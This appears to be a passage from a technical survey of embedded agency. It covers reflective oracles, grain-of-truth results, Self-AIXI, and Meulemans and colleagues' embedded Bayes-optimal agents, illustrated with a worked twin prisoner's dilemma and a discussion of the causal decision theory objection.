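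and asks whether this is greater than ½. With values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. The optimal policy is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, and so it belongs to the class that the agent is reasoning about.

### Grains of truth for players and for Self-AIXI

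Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this closure in 2016 to construct the first large class with a grain of truth. The class contains every computable strategy. They also showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program's estimates can converge to the oracle's answers. Finally, they proved that if players who do not know the game use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game the probability that a player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

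According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the repeated game and simply maximise expected reward. They provide one by constructing a strategy within the class that assigns any sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability assigned by any other strategy in the class. Players who use this strategy as their belief about each other eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

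In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Both players have to randomise, but a player who maximises expected reward has a reason to do so only if both sides have exactly the same value. Foster and Young used this to argue that learning must fail, because any small random change in the rewards would break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can make the values exactly equal through its treatment of programs that never halt. This answers the mathematical objection but makes the result depend heavily on the oracle.

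Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players share one oracle. An oracle is a more natural assumption for a single agent that predicts itself, and they use one to construct a version of Self-AIXI whose policy has positive weight in ζ. This guarantees the first assumption of Catt and colleagues' theorem but not the second. AIQI relies on the same technique.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

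Meulemans and colleagues replace Self-AIXI's two mixtures with one. Each hypothesis is a universe λ, a joint distribution over the agent's actions and percepts, and the agent's belief is

ρ(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) = Σ_λ w(λ) · λ(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ)

The agent updates the weights after each action as well as each percept. An *embedded Bayes-optimal agent* chooses the policy with the highest value, using ρ(e | ha) to predict percepts. It is an action-evidential agent, like joint AIXI. For these conditional probabilities to be defined, ρ must give every action positive probability after every history, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty".

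A one-step version uses ρ to predict the agent's own later actions, as Self-AIXI uses ζ. If beliefs about the policy and the environment are independent, the joint belief again makes no difference.

If the true universe has a grain of truth in ρ, the merging theorem implies that the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth. The condition is unusual because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the prior changes the policy and therefore the universe that the prior has to cover. In the decoupled theory, μ does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

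Joint AIXI may not meet this condition. To meet it, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a class of universes that contains the agents reasoning about it. They also propose an alternative oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers queries about ρ's own predictions. It leaves the missing probability of programs that never halt unassigned. But all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

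Coupled beliefs can speed up learning when agents resemble each other. Suppose an agent gives prior weight 1/1,000 to its own actual policy and the same weight to the other player's, and gives probability ½ to the hypothesis that the two agents are copies. If they are copies, the bound on the total prediction error (measured as relative entropy) is about ln 2,000, or 7.6. With independent beliefs it is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. These are only upper bounds, and the real errors may not differ. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior already favours universes in which the agents are copies, because one program used twice has a shorter description than two different programs.

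### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards for the first player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In the version that Meulemans and colleagues analyse, the copies play repeatedly but care only about the current round. They do not know that they are copies. Each assigns prior probability α to the hypothesis that they are, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other player's policy was drawn independently from the same list of deterministic policies.

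Let mₖ be the share of policies on the list, by weight, that would defect in each of the first k rounds against an opponent who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the players are copies is

c = α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ)

The agent's probability c that the other player is its copy rises when their actions match, because copies are certain to match, while independent policies match only by chance. If the players are copies, the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and gains 1 by cooperating. If they are independent, cooperating loses 1 whatever the other player does. Cooperating is therefore worth 2c − 1 more than defecting in expectation, so the agent cooperates once c exceeds ½.

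For example, let α = 0.1, and suppose that in each of the first five rounds half of the remaining policies would switch to cooperation:

| Round | Probability of a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. This outcome depends on the prior. If policies that never stop defecting made up 20% of the list, α would have to exceed 1/6 for the agents ever to start cooperating, so with α = 0.1 they would defect forever.

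### Embedded equilibria

This cooperation cannot occur in a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium holds the other player's policy fixed when one player considers a change. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs about the universe, and these beliefs agree with the true distribution over histories. The only constraint on beliefs about actions that never occur is that they must be limits of beliefs that give every action positive probability. For instance, an agent may assign probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. As ε goes to zero, the agent becomes certain of cooperation but still expects the other player to defect if it defects itself.

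In repeated games, embedded Bayes-optimal agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty provably come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. For every ε there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, their beliefs about the rest of the game are within ε of the truth. If all the agents also share the same mixture ρ, their play approaches that of an approximate *embedded equilibrium*, in which all agents agree on what a deviation would indicate about the others.

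In general environments, where agents also have to learn their rewards, subjective embedded equilibrium excludes very little. In any such environment, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent believes that deviating would be disastrous, as under a dogmatic prior.

Ordinary, decoupled agents can also cooperate in that setting. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of one that assigns weight α to an environment that copies its current action. This agent cooperates under the same condition as the embedded agent, but it does so because it wrongly models its action as causing the other player's. A joint belief is therefore not necessary for cooperation, but it has the advantage that the hypothesis of a second copy is true and simple, whereas a decoupled agent has to give a large prior weight to a false environment.

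### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that the embedded agent mistakes evidence about the other player's choice for influence over it, since the players choose at the same time and neither choice can affect the other. In the first five rounds of the example, a causal agent with the same prior expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, no matter how sure it is that it faces a copy.

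Meulemans and colleagues argue that judging an action not taken always requires an assumption about what else would have been different. Classical game theory assumes that the other policies would stay the same. This is false for two copies of one program, because if one had chosen differently, so would the other. One copy therefore cannot cooperate while the other defects. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as behaving as if an agent's actions decided which universe it lives in, even though that universe may be fixed in advance. They also give a practical reason for this approach. Sequence models learn conditional probabilities, and it is hard to make them predict the effects of interventions.

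The answer is convincing for exact copies, since two embedded agents in the example eventually earn 2 per round, while two causal agents earn 1. Wrongly guessing that the other player is a copy also does little harm if that player soon does something different. The agent loses 1 in that round, drops the copy hypothesis and defects from then on.

But as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, a prior can link a policy to an environment for any reason, not only similar reasoning. An embedded agent that believes in the parasite from the toxoplasmosis problem would not pet the kitten, even though petting it does no harm. The argument about copies does not justify that choice, so the defence depends on the prior as well as the decision rule.

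### Which parts of the interface remain

In these models, a universe still generates actions and percepts in strict alternation. When several agents interact, they all act at once and then all receive their percepts, so the world does not change while one of them is thinking. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and fixed in advance. Each action and percept must also be encoded as a bit string, and the agent's predictions depend on the encoding.

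The model of the world now includes the agent's policy, but the Bayes-optimal version sets this part of the model aside when it plans, replacing ρ's predictions of its later actions with whatever policy it is considering. If damp in room B corrupts the robot's memory, a universe can describe this, and ρ can learn to predict the erratic actions that follow. The Bayes-optimal version still plans as if the robot will carry out the chosen policy. The one-step version seems better suited to this case because it values each action using the behaviour that ρ predicts.

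Both versions also evaluate actions given the history so far rather than whole policies. In a single round of counterfactual mugging, an embedded agent that has seen heads refuses to pay, as an agent using the ordinary Bellman equation does.

The agents also need unlimited computation. Even the most tractable reflective oracles are only limit computable, and the Bayes-optimal version has to plan over an infinite future. The theory doesn't model a real agent that runs out of time before its next action is due.
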